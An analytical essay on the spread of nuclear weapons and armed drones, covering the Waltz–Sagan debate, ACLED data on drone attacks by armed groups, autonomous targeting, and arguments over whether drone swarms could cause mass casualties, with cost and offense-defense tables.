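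All these calculations assume that *p* stays the same when another actor joins. Among nuclear-armed states it might fall, because each new one could also retaliate against an attacker. *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (Intriligator and Brito, 1981) presents a model in which more nuclear states may lower the chance that anyone starts a nuclear war on purpose, while raising the chance of an accidental one. Fear of retaliation can restrain a government considering an attack, but it cannot prevent a faulty sensor, and every new arsenal adds sensors, crews and warheads that could be involved in an accident.

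Brito and Intriligator (1996), in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, pointed out that a model has to predict how much *p* changes for each state, as well as the direction. Suppose nine nuclear states each have a 0.001 chance of starting a deliberate war in a year. Adding a tenth lowers the total risk only if it cuts each state's chance to below 0.0009, a fall of more than 10 per cent. If each state also has a fixed 0.0005 chance of causing a war by accident, its chance of starting a deliberate one has to fall by more than 15 per cent to reduce the overall risk. With a hundred times as many actors, *p* would have to fall to a hundredth of its original value to keep the risk the same.

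### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

The best-known argument that *p* would fall comes from *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981). Kenneth Waltz, an American international relations theorist, expected 10, 12 or 18 states to have nuclear weapons one day and thought their slow spread might make war less likely. He argued that governments gamble on conventional wars because defeat usually seems distant and the damage limited. For example, Britain and France drifted into the Crimean War in the 1850s expecting an easy win. But a government that attacks a nuclear-armed state could lose its cities within hours, so it holds back even if retaliation is not certain.

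On this view, a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack. If a new nuclear state deployed ten real weapons and ten dummies, no attacker could be confident of destroying every real one. The state's threat to retaliate would also be believable, because a country usually cares more about keeping its own territory than an attacker does about taking it.

Waltz rejected the worry that newcomers would have reckless rulers. He pointed out that Idi Amin of Uganda stopped goading Britain once it looked as if British troops might come, and that Muammar Gaddafi of Libya also became cautious when punishment might have threatened his hold on power. Deterrence can work on rulers who are not very rational, as long as they care about what they could lose. Waltz thought they did, because "rulers want to have a country that they can continue to rule".

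The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *More Will Be Worse*, a revised version of a 1994 article, replied that governments do not act like one sensible person. Armed forces follow routines, pursue narrow goals and compete for budgets, which can work against the state's interests. Sagan took most of his evidence from the United States. Because its military was professional and under firm civilian control, he expected any failures he found there to be worse in other countries.

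Stable deterrence requires that no state attack a rival that is still building its arsenal. In mid-1954 a study group of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured provoking a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a real threat, according to a memorandum of the time. President Eisenhower refused. That June he asked a group of officers, "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" Sagan worries that a new nuclear state may have officers who favour such a war but no leader like Eisenhower to overrule them.

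Nuclear forces also have to survive a first strike. States do not always ensure this, though Waltz assumed they would because it was so clearly in their interest. The leaders of the US Navy were reluctant to build the missile submarines that became the safest part of the American arsenal, and the programme's supporters had to seek backing from a civilian committee. China tested its first bomb in 1964 but had no secure second-strike capability until the early 1980s. A predictable routine can also make a larger force vulnerable. In June 1967 Egypt's air force was larger than Israel's, but its dawn patrols always ended at 7.30. Israel attacked at 7.45, when the planes had landed to refuel and their crews were at breakfast.

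Stable deterrence also requires that nobody sets off a nuclear weapon by accident or without permission. Sagan found more near-accidents in the American record than people had recognised. During the Cuban missile crisis, a radar operator loaded a test tape, and officers at the US air defence command believed that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. At a base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own authority, and evidence was later altered, which hid this from their superiors. Precautions also caused danger. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling above its warning radar at Thule in Greenland to check whether a lost signal meant a Soviet attack. In January 1968, one of these bombers crashed near the base with thermonuclear weapons on board. None of the weapons caused a nuclear explosion, but if one had, it would have looked like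 a Soviet attack.

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a blog post, calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan needs to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. The exponent *N* expresses the same point. But this is a little unfair to Waltz, who credited nuclear weapons with preventing large conventional wars, a benefit the formula leaves out. If a few more nuclear states prevented a war that would have killed millions, a slightly higher risk of nuclear use might be worth accepting. The American accidents can also support either side. Sagan compares the Cold War to a walk across thin ice, but someone who agrees with Waltz can answer that none of the accidents led to nuclear war.

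Accidental risk can also rise without any new nuclear states. Zatsepina (2026) concludes in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that, under present conditions, more AI in nuclear decisions would not increase stability, the effect Waltz thought more nuclear weapons could have. AI may leave leaders less time to decide, and a system can misread an opponent's signals even when it works as its designers intended. The argument is conceptual, and Zatsepina does not claim to know how Russia, her main case, uses AI.

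### Waltz's premises without a country to protect

Waltz's argument about states relied on their sensitivity to losses, which many non-state armed groups share. Leaders of insurgencies and cartels usually want to stay alive and keep their fighters and income, and a group that governs territory could also lose towns and tax revenue. A suicide attacker, or a cult that wants the world to end, may not be sensitive to losses at all.

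Even when a group weighs the consequences of attacking, a government may have little left to threaten it with. Waltz's argument depends on a loss so large that even a slight chance of it deters. A scattered group has no cities to lose, and governments are often already trying to destroy what it does have, such as leaders, money and safe houses. A threat deters only to the extent that attacking would leave the group worse off than not attacking. If the government is going to hunt its members either way, that difference is small.

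Waltz found it easy to believe that Hitler would have fired nuclear weapons in 1945 if he had had them, whatever the consequences for Germany. But he argued that no country would press a nuclear-armed state to the point of decisive defeat. Governments usually do seek the decisive defeat of terrorist groups, however. Waltz also argued that a losing ruler's subordinates may stop obeying, as when Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare early in 1945 and nobody carried it out. But a lone attacker has no subordinates who could refuse, and a group with autonomous weapons needs fewer of them.

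He doubted that any state would risk an anonymous nuclear attack, because it could never be sure of staying unidentified. A group that builds weapons from shop-bought parts probably has a better chance than a state of hiding its role, and less to lose if it fails.

The time and expertise needed to build nuclear weapons kept some dangerous actors from acquiring them. Waltz expected unstable governments not to try, because a weapons programme takes years of steady administration and a team of trained scientists. Disorganised groups don't face these barriers when they use drones made from consumer parts or downloaded AI models. He also thought it fortunate that nuclear weapons spread slowly, which gave other states time to adjust. By contrast, anyone with a fast connection can copy a released model in hours.

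Of Waltz's premises, the one that best fits actors without territory is that weapons are easy to hide. He asked why governments couldn't hide bombs if everybody believed that terrorist gangs could. Hidden weapons discourage a first strike between two states because the state that is attacked can still use them to hit the attacker's territory. If the attacker has no territory, hiding its weapons protects the attacker without making the victim any safer.

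## How many armed groups have drones, and how autonomous the drones are

ACLED's figure of 469 non-state armed groups dates from December 2025 and covers five years. Only 58 of those groups attacked with a drone for the first time in 2025. ACLED describes the growth since 2020 as exponential, but adoption may since have slowed. If the other 411 groups all began between 2021 and 2024, about 103 a year were starting then, nearly twice the number for 2025. (The rate would have been steady only if about 180 of them had already used drones before 2021.)

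A single drone attack in five years puts a group on the list, so the list may include groups that have since broken up or run out of drones. It leaves out governments and any group that owns drones but has never attacked with them. Non-state groups used drones in at least 17 countries during 2025, which means many of them are fighting in the same few wars, so their decisions to attack are unlikely to be statistically independent.

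ACLED counts attacks by different rules, which are set out in its data guide (ACLED 2026). It records all air and drone strikes by the same actors in the same place on the same day as one event, whether they involve one drone or 40. If drones are used in a gun battle, ACLED records the event as a battle and mentions the drones only in a written note. The notes sometimes include the type of drone, but too irregularly to show a trend in autonomy.

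### Colombia, the Sahel and Myanmar

Drone attacks in Colombia rose steeply from 2023 to 2025. ACLED recorded one in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333 in the same years. By ACLED's count, the attacks also spread from 12 municipalities in 2024 to 41 in 2025.

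ACLED has recorded about 670 armed-drone events in Latin America since 2018, more than 72 per cent of them between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Greater Belize Media's *Drones Are Becoming Organized Crime’s Weapon of Choice Across Latin America*. The Californian broadcaster KEYT reports that 97 of the 182 affected municipalities are in Colombia. Drone attacks in Mexico have reached 17 of the 32 states and were most frequent in 2024, according to ACLED data in Infobae's *Drones del narco atacaron en 17 estados de México* (2026).

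Older figures for Mexico conflict with these totals. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites five cartel drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. These add up to 605 in Mexico alone, but ACLED's total implies fewer than 190 events in the whole region before 2025. Different sources and counting rules probably explain most of the gap. But if ACLED missed many early attacks, some of the steep regional rise in its data may be due to better reporting.

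Drone attacks have multiplied in the Sahel and the Lake Chad Basin, but the number of armed groups carrying them out has stayed small. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) dates the region's first drone strike by an armed group to September 2023 and analyses 245 drone incidents in seven countries between then and July 2026. It names four groups that now operate armed drones. The most active is JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, and the most advanced is the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg-led separatist group in northern Mali. The other two are branches of Islamic State.

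Counts for a single group also vary widely. Dass (2025), in *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack*, counted at least 17 armed drone attacks by JNIM since September 2023. Five months later, The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reported more than 100 cases of drone violence by the group in three years.

Myanmar has had far more groups using drones. Armed groups there have used drones at one of the highest rates in the world since the military coup of February 2021, according to *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Drones were rare there before the coup. ACLED describes a resistance of hundreds of armed groups, so Myanmar may account for a large share of the 469. Most of these groups are fighting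 the same army.

According to the defence website War on the Rocks, more than 90 per cent of drone attacks by non-state actors take place in the Middle East and North Africa. If that is right, attacks in Colombia, the Sahel and Myanmar are still a small part of the world total, though they have increased.

### Deaths per attack

Most drone attacks by armed groups kill few people or none. In Colombia, drones killed 20 people and injured 297 in 2025, according to defence ministry figures in Al Jazeera's *'Hear them before I see them'*. That is about one death for every 17 of the year's 333 attacks, and at most two of them can have killed ten or more people. Lyammouri and Milnes write that the Sahel's most advanced drone attacks often do minimal damage.

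Higher death tolls are harder to attribute to drones. Dass reports that Islamic State's Sahel branch used drones that explode on impact in a May 2025 attack that killed 64 soldiers at Eknewan, Niger. The toll does not show how many of them the drones killed. Lyammouri and Milnes also date the branch's first confirmed drone operation only to January 2026, eight months later, when it raided the main military airfield in Niger's capital. United Nations sanctions monitors thought the group had probably used drones in that raid for reconnaissance and coordination, according to Infobae's *Drones para atacar y rescates multimillonarios para financiarse* (2026).

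Drones can kill thousands of people over a longer period. In Sudan, they killed at least 2,670 people in 2025, according to an ACLED count reported in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). The total includes deaths from strikes by both the army and the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army. In Haiti, drone strikes by the security forces killed at least 1,243 people in about 11 months, according to Human Rights Watch findings reported by Greater Belize Media. Those were a government's drones, but the figure suggests that the technology could kill many more people than it has in Colombia.

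The evidence shows clear growth in the number of groups that can kill or injure a few people at a time with drones. If a destructive actor is a group that can kill ten people in one attack, drones have probably created few new ones, because most insurgencies and cartels could already do that with rifles or a car bomb. Drones mainly let them attack from further away and over walls. The evidence shows no growth in the number of groups that can kill a thousand people in one attack.

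### How drones and skills spread

Many armed groups start with commercial drones, which can cost only a few hundred dollars. Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo attribute the rapid spread of drones in Myanmar to commercial components, openly available knowledge, decentralised networks that share it, and improvised production. Groups also capture drones from the forces they fight. Dass gives Islamic State West Africa Province and the Somali jihadist group al-Shabaab as examples.

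State sponsors can supply larger weapons in greater numbers. Networks linked to the United Arab Emirates supply the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan, according to ACLED. Iran has helped the Houthis in Yemen become proficient with drones, and the Houthis have passed their expertise on to al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, which has close ties to al-Shabaab. In September 2024, security forces in the Somali region of Puntland arrested seven men who were smuggling armed drones, apparently from the Houthis to al-Shabaab.

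The 2019 attack on the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq is weak evidence of what an armed group can do alone, because Iranian forces reportedly helped with it and may have launched it themselves. In that attack, 25 drones and missiles got past advanced air defences and damaged Abqaiq and a second site. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* (O'Neill, 2024), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, compares it with a 2006 attack on the same plant, in which guards killed al-Qaeda attackers who arrived with car bombs and the plant escaped damage. O'Neill presents the contrast as a sign of how easily others can now use such technology against states.

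Drone skills spread when people move between wars. An FLA spokesman told Reuters that Ukrainian instructors gave its members a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023, which helped the group set up its drone unit. Axadle's *African Insurgents Take to the Skies as Aerial Threats Expand*, which is a rewritten version of the Reuters report, adds that Reuters could not verify who the trainers were and that Ukraine denies aiding armed groups in the region. According to Dass, an FLA officer linked to its drone operations joined JNIM in mid-2024, and JNIM's drone activity increased. Dass also cites a United Nations report that 13 Islamic State trainers from the Middle East reached the Lake Chad Basin in late 2024. Islamic State West Africa Province carried out its first armed drone attacks that December.

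Something similar may have happened in Latin America. Mexican groups have sought out former Colombian soldiers for their expertise with explosives, and Ukrainian counterintelligence has reportedly investigated whether people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones. Kempkey and colleagues note that cartel attacks were rising before those reports appeared. They conclude that human skill has transferred so far, but AI knowledge has not.

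### Autonomous target selection by states

States already use autonomous weapons against radars. One is Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives at any radar whose signal matches its catalogue. O'Neill describes its software as hard-coded and predictable. Russia's Lancet, which Russian forces use widely in Ukraine, reportedly has similar functions, though O'Neill calls this uncertain.

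Evidence that drones themselves choose which vehicles or people to attack is weaker. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The agency had examined the hardware, but it was describing an enemy's weapon, and the hardware doesn't show how Russian crews used it. In much of the reporting on Ukraine, "AI drones" are drones with automatic terminal guidance, which steers them to a target a pilot has already chosen. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026), a former research director of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, judged from Ukraine and the Levant that autonomous force was "still a work in progress".

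The most famous early case involves the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target. In 2020, forces of Libya's internationally recognised government, supported by Turkey, pursued General Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down" these troops, and that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. Many news outlets took this to mean that a machine had, for the first time, killed people without a human order.

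The panel's report did not identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target, or anyone killed by one. It also said that the troops had been "remotely engaged", which could mean that pilots were in control. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to make the decision to attack. Even if the Kargu-2 did choose its targets in Libya, it did so for a government with a foreign supplier.

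None of the attacks described above in Latin America, Myanmar or the Sahel is confirmed to have involved a drone that chose its own target. The closest case may be in FLA footage, where operators adjust the lock on a target after a first hit and strike it again as it moves for cover. Software may have helped to follow the target, but a person had selected it. A group could still have used an autonomous weapon without outsiders noticing.

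### Homemade and off-the-shelf autonomous weapons

O'Neill considers the spread of autonomous weapons inevitable and divides them into three categories. Minimum viable weapons combine homemade parts with ordinary commercial technology, and O'Neill thinks non-state groups that see a benefit in them can obtain them. They are often fragile, and one alone would make little difference to a modern army, though large numbers could. Military off-the-shelf weapons are more capable finished products, and price is the main limit on who can buy them. Boutique weapons are very expensive systems that only the richest states can develop and maintain.

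Many more groups could use autonomous weapons if the minimum viable kind worked well enough. O'Neill's definition of that kind sets a low bar, because the weapon doesn't have to tell one kind of target from another. The paper also relies on a literature review that ended in April 2023 and on three expert interviews. It is better evidence that the components were available than that anyone had combined them successfully.

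Fishman argues that armed groups can make use of cruder autonomy than armies can. An army worries that an autonomous weapon will miss, waste an expensive munition or kill the wrong people and cause a scandal. Terrorist groups often attack civilians with cheap weapons, so a mistake costs them less. Freely available image-recognition models that can only sort people and vehicles into broad categories might be good enough for them. He accepts that such models may not change much on the Ukrainian front, where troops hide and use countermeasures, but thinks they could be disastrous among civilians. He expects attacks of this kind within the next few years. (He co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers, and he declares the commercial interest.)

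Landmines lend some support to this argument. Armed groups have laid them for decades, although mines cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. But many groups care whom they kill. Fishman himself notes that terrorists often calibrate their violence carefully, and most drone attacks in Colombia have targeted police, soldiers and rival groups. A rebel group that needs the support of local villagers could lose it if its drones chose the wrong targets. The argument fits some Mexican cartels better because, according to Infobae, they have used drones mainly against communities in contested territory.

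### Why armed groups may be slow to adopt them

A group that can tolerate mistakes can use an autonomous weapon, but it still needs a reason to prefer one. O'Neill calls this reason the "adoption advantage", the value a new weapon adds to what its user already has. Non-state groups may need less of an advantage than armies, since they have fewer established weapons and procedures to replace and are often fighting for survival.

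Autonomy could help armed groups most by reducing the pilot training they need. In March 2026 the FLA launched about 25 drones in two waves at a military camp by the airport in Gao, Mali. The attack took 18 pilots, so it was closer to a mass launch than the swarm described in press reports. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the pilots needed roughly 8,600 hours of training, or nearly 480 each, and that the wider team numbered about 54 people. They extrapolated from Ukrainian training data and adjusted for conditions in the Sahel, so these estimates could be well off. Satellite images from the next day showed no major damage. If software could do most of the flying, a much smaller group might attempt the same attack, though it would first have to get the software working reliably.

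Lyammouri and Milnes think a shortage of drones, more than a lack of skill, is holding the Sahel's armed groups back. The FLA's footage of a major joint assault with JNIM on the town of Kidal in April 2026 shows only four drone strikes. Ukraine, by comparison, produced an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024, and the Sahelian groups have neither an industry nor a state sponsor to supply them on that scale. Autonomy might ease the shortage by reducing the number of drones needed to train pilots. Pilots used an estimated 180 drones in training for the attack on Gao, around seven times as many as they launched.

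Organisation also affects how quickly a group adopts new weapons. Islamic State once claimed 31,500 fighters, but O'Neill describes it as many smaller organisations that often pursued their own aims, so a technique that worked for one unit would not necessarily spread to the others. JNIM has carried out more drone strikes than any other group in the Sahel but has shown no new capability in over a year. It mostly drops explosives from reusable drones, which conserves its supply of drones.

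Some of these barriers are falling. Lyammouri and Milnes find that Sahelian groups now copy one another's techniques faster than before, in as little as two months. They also classify 43 per cent of drone operators in 2025 as basic, down from about 71 per cent in 2024. Fishman recalls that in 2007 he and his colleagues wondered why al-Qaeda was neglecting social media. Three years later, al-Qaeda and its associates were adopting it in earnest.

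Simpler weapons may still be good enough for armed groups. Al-Shabaab used a drone to coordinate and film an attack on a US base in Kenya in January 2020, and it has since recruited engineers. But Dass found that it had not carried out an armed drone attack by October 2025. In October 2017, a lorry bomb in Mogadishu, which the Somali government blamed on al-Shabaab, killed more than 500 people.

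## Mass casualties from drone swarms and defences against them

The Azawad Liberation Front needed 18 pilots to launch about 25 drones at Gao in March 2026. At that rate, an attack with 10,000 drones would take about 7,200 pilots, far more than any armed group is likely to train. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that autonomous weapons would remove this limit, so that a few people with enough of them could kill on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. Russell made this argument to diplomats in Geneva in 2015. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against such weapons, funded *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny autonomous drones massacre politicians and students.

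### Russell's scalability argument

Russell explains the computing term "scalable" in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021). A service is scalable if a thousand times as much hardware can do a thousand times as much work. Google, for example, answers billions of queries a day by adding computers instead of people. Guns don't scale this way because, as Jones (2021) points out in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, an army with twice as many guns also needs twice as many soldiers to fire them.

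The argument has five premises.

1. An autonomous weapon needs no human to supervise each attack.
2. The harm a small group can do therefore depends on how many weapons it has, and hardly at all on how many people.
3. Armed forces will buy such weapons cheaply and in very large numbers.
4. Some of the weapons will reach the black market, and then terrorists.
5. Defences will not stop enough of them.

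*Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*, by Russell, Tegmark and Walsh, gave an early warning that cheap micro-robots could kill thousands of people anonymously. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* quotes a stronger warning, that one person could use black-market weapons to kill "thousands or millions of people".

Premise 1 follows from the definition of an autonomous weapon. Premise 2 is mostly right about the attack itself, but somebody still has to buy, store, maintain and transport the weapons, and that work grows with their number. (Google needs few people per query partly because it has already built the data centres.)

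Premises 3 and 4 are forecasts. Jones thinks the weapons are "bound to proliferate" once major powers start making them, because they need no rare materials and are hard to detect. Russell is more careful. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology), he calls his scenario of mass-produced miniature drones speculative. He also told Breaking Defense that robotic tanks are not his main worry, since a new tank costs about $9 million and there are far cheaper ways to flatten a city. The argument therefore concerns small weapons that kill people, and applies little to most of what armies want to automate.

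In 2015 many arms control campaigners expected such weapons to take 20 to 30 years to arrive, while Russell's colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". Russell thought all the components already existed, which was probably right, and that they would not be hard to combine. But 11 years later nobody is known to have carried out a mass killing of the kind he described, so either combining the components was harder than he expected or the people able to do it had little use for the weapons.

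Jones imagines one person activating hundreds of drones, "if not thousands". If each drone killed one person, an attack with 500 would kill about as many people as the 2017 lorry bomb in Mogadishu. Swarms would pose a new kind of danger only at much higher numbers, and so far only governments have been able to buy that many weapons.

Russell expects two further differences from nuclear weapons. A swarm could select its victims, such as the men of a city or the members of a religious group, and would leave the buildings standing. Killing could also grow from ten people to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious threshold. That would complicate deterrence by punishment, because a government that threatens to retaliate has to say what it would retaliate against, and a slowly growing series of drone attacks has no starting point as clear as a nuclear explosion.

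### Which swarms are weapons of mass destruction

*Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for a US Air Force research centre, examined Russell's claim. The US government alone had used 20 definitions of "weapon of mass destruction", so Kallenborn asked instead why people set nuclear, chemical and biological weapons apart from others. He found three reasons: they can do much more harm, they raise special moral concerns because they kill civilians indiscriminately, and they work by unusual means such as disease or radiation.

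A large enough swarm could pass any threshold of harm, but it does that harm by ordinary means, since explosives and bullets work the same way whatever carries them. On the moral test, a swarm is much like any other long-range weapon if a person chooses the targets. Kallenborn thinks drones that move and choose targets by themselves cannot yet tell civilians from soldiers well enough. Only armed, fully autonomous swarms therefore qualify, on the grounds of harm and morality but not means.

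Kallenborn's classification of drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction depends on their being indiscriminate, while Russell fears that they will be selective. Both could be right if a swarm can target a particular group of people but often misjudges who belongs to it. Kallenborn adds that one drone's mistake may spread to the whole swarm. By his reasoning, though, a swarm with better target recognition might no longer count as a weapon of mass destruction, even if it were just as deadly.

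Russell's argument depends on autonomy but not much on swarming. Ten thousand drones that didn't communicate with one another could still kill a great many people in a crowded city, though some would be wasted on the same targets. Kallenborn accepts that any autonomous weapon capable of mass casualties might qualify as a weapon of mass destruction. He regards communication between drones as a serious technical challenge, particularly for non-state groups. That challenge may hinder coordinated attacks on defended targets, but it would hinder attacks on crowds much less.

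The label "weapon of mass destruction" has practical consequences. Treaties ban such weapons from the seabed and from orbit, and using them can change how other countries are willing to respond. Kallenborn cites a 2012 *Washington Post* poll in which 17 per cent of Americans supported military involvement in Syria, but 63 per cent would support it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. If the public came to see drone swarms the same way, states might face a higher risk of punishment for using them.

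Kallenborn still thinks swarms would make poor strategic deterrents. A deterrent has to be reliable, and an enemy can shoot at drones, jam them, deceive their software or block them with nets. He cites an inventory of 537 counter-drone products on the market. Little protects a city from a nuclear warhead once it arrives, so a government that wants to deter another has good reason to prefer nuclear weapons.

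A terrorist group needs less reliability from a swarm than a government that threatens to destroy an enemy's capital, whose threat is empty if the swarm fails. If the group sends a swarm into a crowd and nine drones in ten fail, the tenth may still kill someone. Kallenborn expects swarms to be highly effective against civilians, who have little or no protection. His finding about deterrence is good news for the balance between major powers, but it does not make mass killing less likely.

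### The exchange between Scharre and Russell

Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, criticised the film *Slaughterbots* in December 2017. In a summary published by CNAS (2017), the think tank where he works, he calls it "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes him as saying that it was too late to stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, just as nobody can stop them from using cars.

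He disputed four assumptions about scale: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise large coordinated attacks. He wrote that the drones in the film "could be defeated by something as simple as chicken wire".

Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018, and the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes parts of their reply. They pointed out that the Switchblade, a small American drone for attacking people, was already in mass production. It needed a human operator, but they expected production to rise dramatically once one person could launch thousands. They also cited a 2016 test in which three US fighter aircraft released 103 small drones that flew as a group.

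Neither example fully answers Scharre, because the Switchblade was not autonomous and the 103 drones were unarmed. The forecast about quantity has held up better. Ukraine produced an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024, but most were remotely operated and meant for use against soldiers and vehicles, so mass production came without the autonomy that was expected to cause it. Scharre was right that governments would not build these drones to massacre civilians, but drones built for the front can also kill civilians, so their intended purpose offers little protection.

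The reply's main evidence on defence came from the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Britain badly needed a countermeasure, but after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties its defences were at most 1.5 per cent effective, which was worse than at the start.

The V-1, a pilotless flying bomb that Germany launched at London from June 1944, is a closer comparison and supports the opposite conclusion. British guns at first destroyed only a small share of them. By the end of August, with better radar and shells that exploded near their targets, the guns were shooting down around three quarters of those they engaged. V-1s still killed about 6,000 people in Britain. They flew straight and level, whereas small drones can manoeuvre. This suggests that a rich state at war can improve its defences in months, but that thousands of people may die in the meantime.

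Chicken wire is a good defence for a window or a parked vehicle, but it is little use to a crowd in a street, and someone has to put it up before the attack. Scharre refuted the film's claim that people would be helpless by showing that defences exist, but he did not show that they would be in place where most people live and work.

The two sides also disagreed about what terrorists could obtain. The reply estimated Islamic State's 2015 budget at $2 billion, "probably enough to buy millions of weapons" if the black market had them, and suggested that in bulk each drone might cost less than a Kalashnikov rifle. It also argued that autonomy would let non-state groups attack on a scale that only states can otherwise reach. Scharre's doubt that terrorists could organise large attacks is less convincing if software does the coordinating. His view that governments can keep military weapons away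 from terrorists is more convincing, because the black market could sell these drones only if factories made them, and a government would probably notice if a million military drones went missing.

### Prices and output

In a chapter on whether swarms could cause a global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke define such a catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. They think this is unlikely in the near term because swarms are too expensive and there are too few of them. In the abstract, they call swarms "uncompetitive" with existing means of mass destruction, but in the chapter itself they say only that swarms look less cost-effective than most such weapons, though "not dramatically so".

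Maas and colleagues take their main estimate for swarms from Aguirre. He supposed that a small autonomous drone might cost $100, that half would succeed, and that delivery would double the total cost. An attack with 100,000 casualties would then take 200,000 drones and $40 million. Maas and colleagues compare this with estimates of $18 million to $53 million for one North Korean nuclear warhead. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed about 140,000 people, so on these figures a swarm and a warhead would cost roughly the same per casualty.

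Actual drone prices make swarms look more dangerous. In March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year for roughly $2.6 billion, or just under $600 each. These drones are mostly piloted, and an autonomous version might cost more. The success rate matters even more than the price. Colombia had about one death for every 17 drone attacks in 2025, compared with Aguirre's figure of one casualty for every two drones. The table applies his method to these figures, including his doubling for delivery.

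| Assumptions | Drones for 100,000 casualties | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre: $100 each, one casualty per two drones | 200,000 | $40 million |
| Ukrainian price of $600, one casualty per two drones | 200,000 | $240 million |
| Ukrainian price of $600, one death per 17 drones, as in Colombia | 1.7 million | $2 billion |

The last row understates the harm an attacker could do to an unprotected crowd, since most of the Colombian attacks were on police, soldiers and rival groups. But it overstates the harm done per drone, because some of those attacks used several drones. Even in the middle row, the swarm costs about five to thirteen times as much as the warhead. The warhead estimate leaves out most of the cost of a nuclear programme, and no armed group can buy a warhead. For such a group, the realistic alternative to a swarm is a lorry bomb or a team of gunmen.

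Drone output has changed much more than price. Maas and colleagues relied on a 2019 forecast that buyers worldwide would acquire about 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones over a decade. Ukraine alone now makes more drones than that in a fortnight, although most are much smaller and cheaper than those in the forecast. At Aguirre's success rate, killing a million people would take two million drones, slightly fewer than Ukraine's estimated output for 2024. A country at war can therefore make enough airframes for a catastrophe as Maas and colleagues define it, so their argument that production is too limited no longer holds for states.

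Money and factories are still a barrier for non-state groups, but perhaps not the biggest. Islamic State at its richest might have afforded the second row of the table, but hardly the third. It would also have needed a seller, a reliable autonomous version, and a way to collect 200,000 weapons without anyone noticing. Maas and colleagues think secrecy would be difficult at this scale. These obstacles shrink quickly as the number of people targeted falls. An attack on a thousand people might take a hundredth as many drones, which a group could hide much more easily.

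### Does more spending favour attackers or defenders?

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) offers a way to work out who benefits if drones become cheaper and attackers and defenders both have more of them. It argues that in several kinds of conflict, added investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their model of a ground invasion shows why. An attacker can cross a border at ten points. At most one unit of troops fits at each point, and each defender can stop two attackers. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own at as few points as possible. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point and meets only a tenth of a unit. Those defenders stop two tenths of the attacking unit, and the other eight tenths get through.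 The table shows what happens as both sides grow equally.

| Units on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Small defending forces leave gaps, and a larger attacking force can exploit more of them. Once the defender has half a unit at every point, no gaps remain, and further growth on both sides doesn't help the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. If a system has ten flaws and both sides find them at random, the attacker knows of 0.9 unpatched flaws on average when each side has found one, 2.5 when each has found five, and none when both have found all ten.

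Missile defence probably doesn't follow this pattern. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through. That is 25 out of 100 or 250 out of 1,000, even if the ship has enough interceptors to fire two at every missile. To stop them all, the defender would need interceptors packed so closely that they would get in one another's way.

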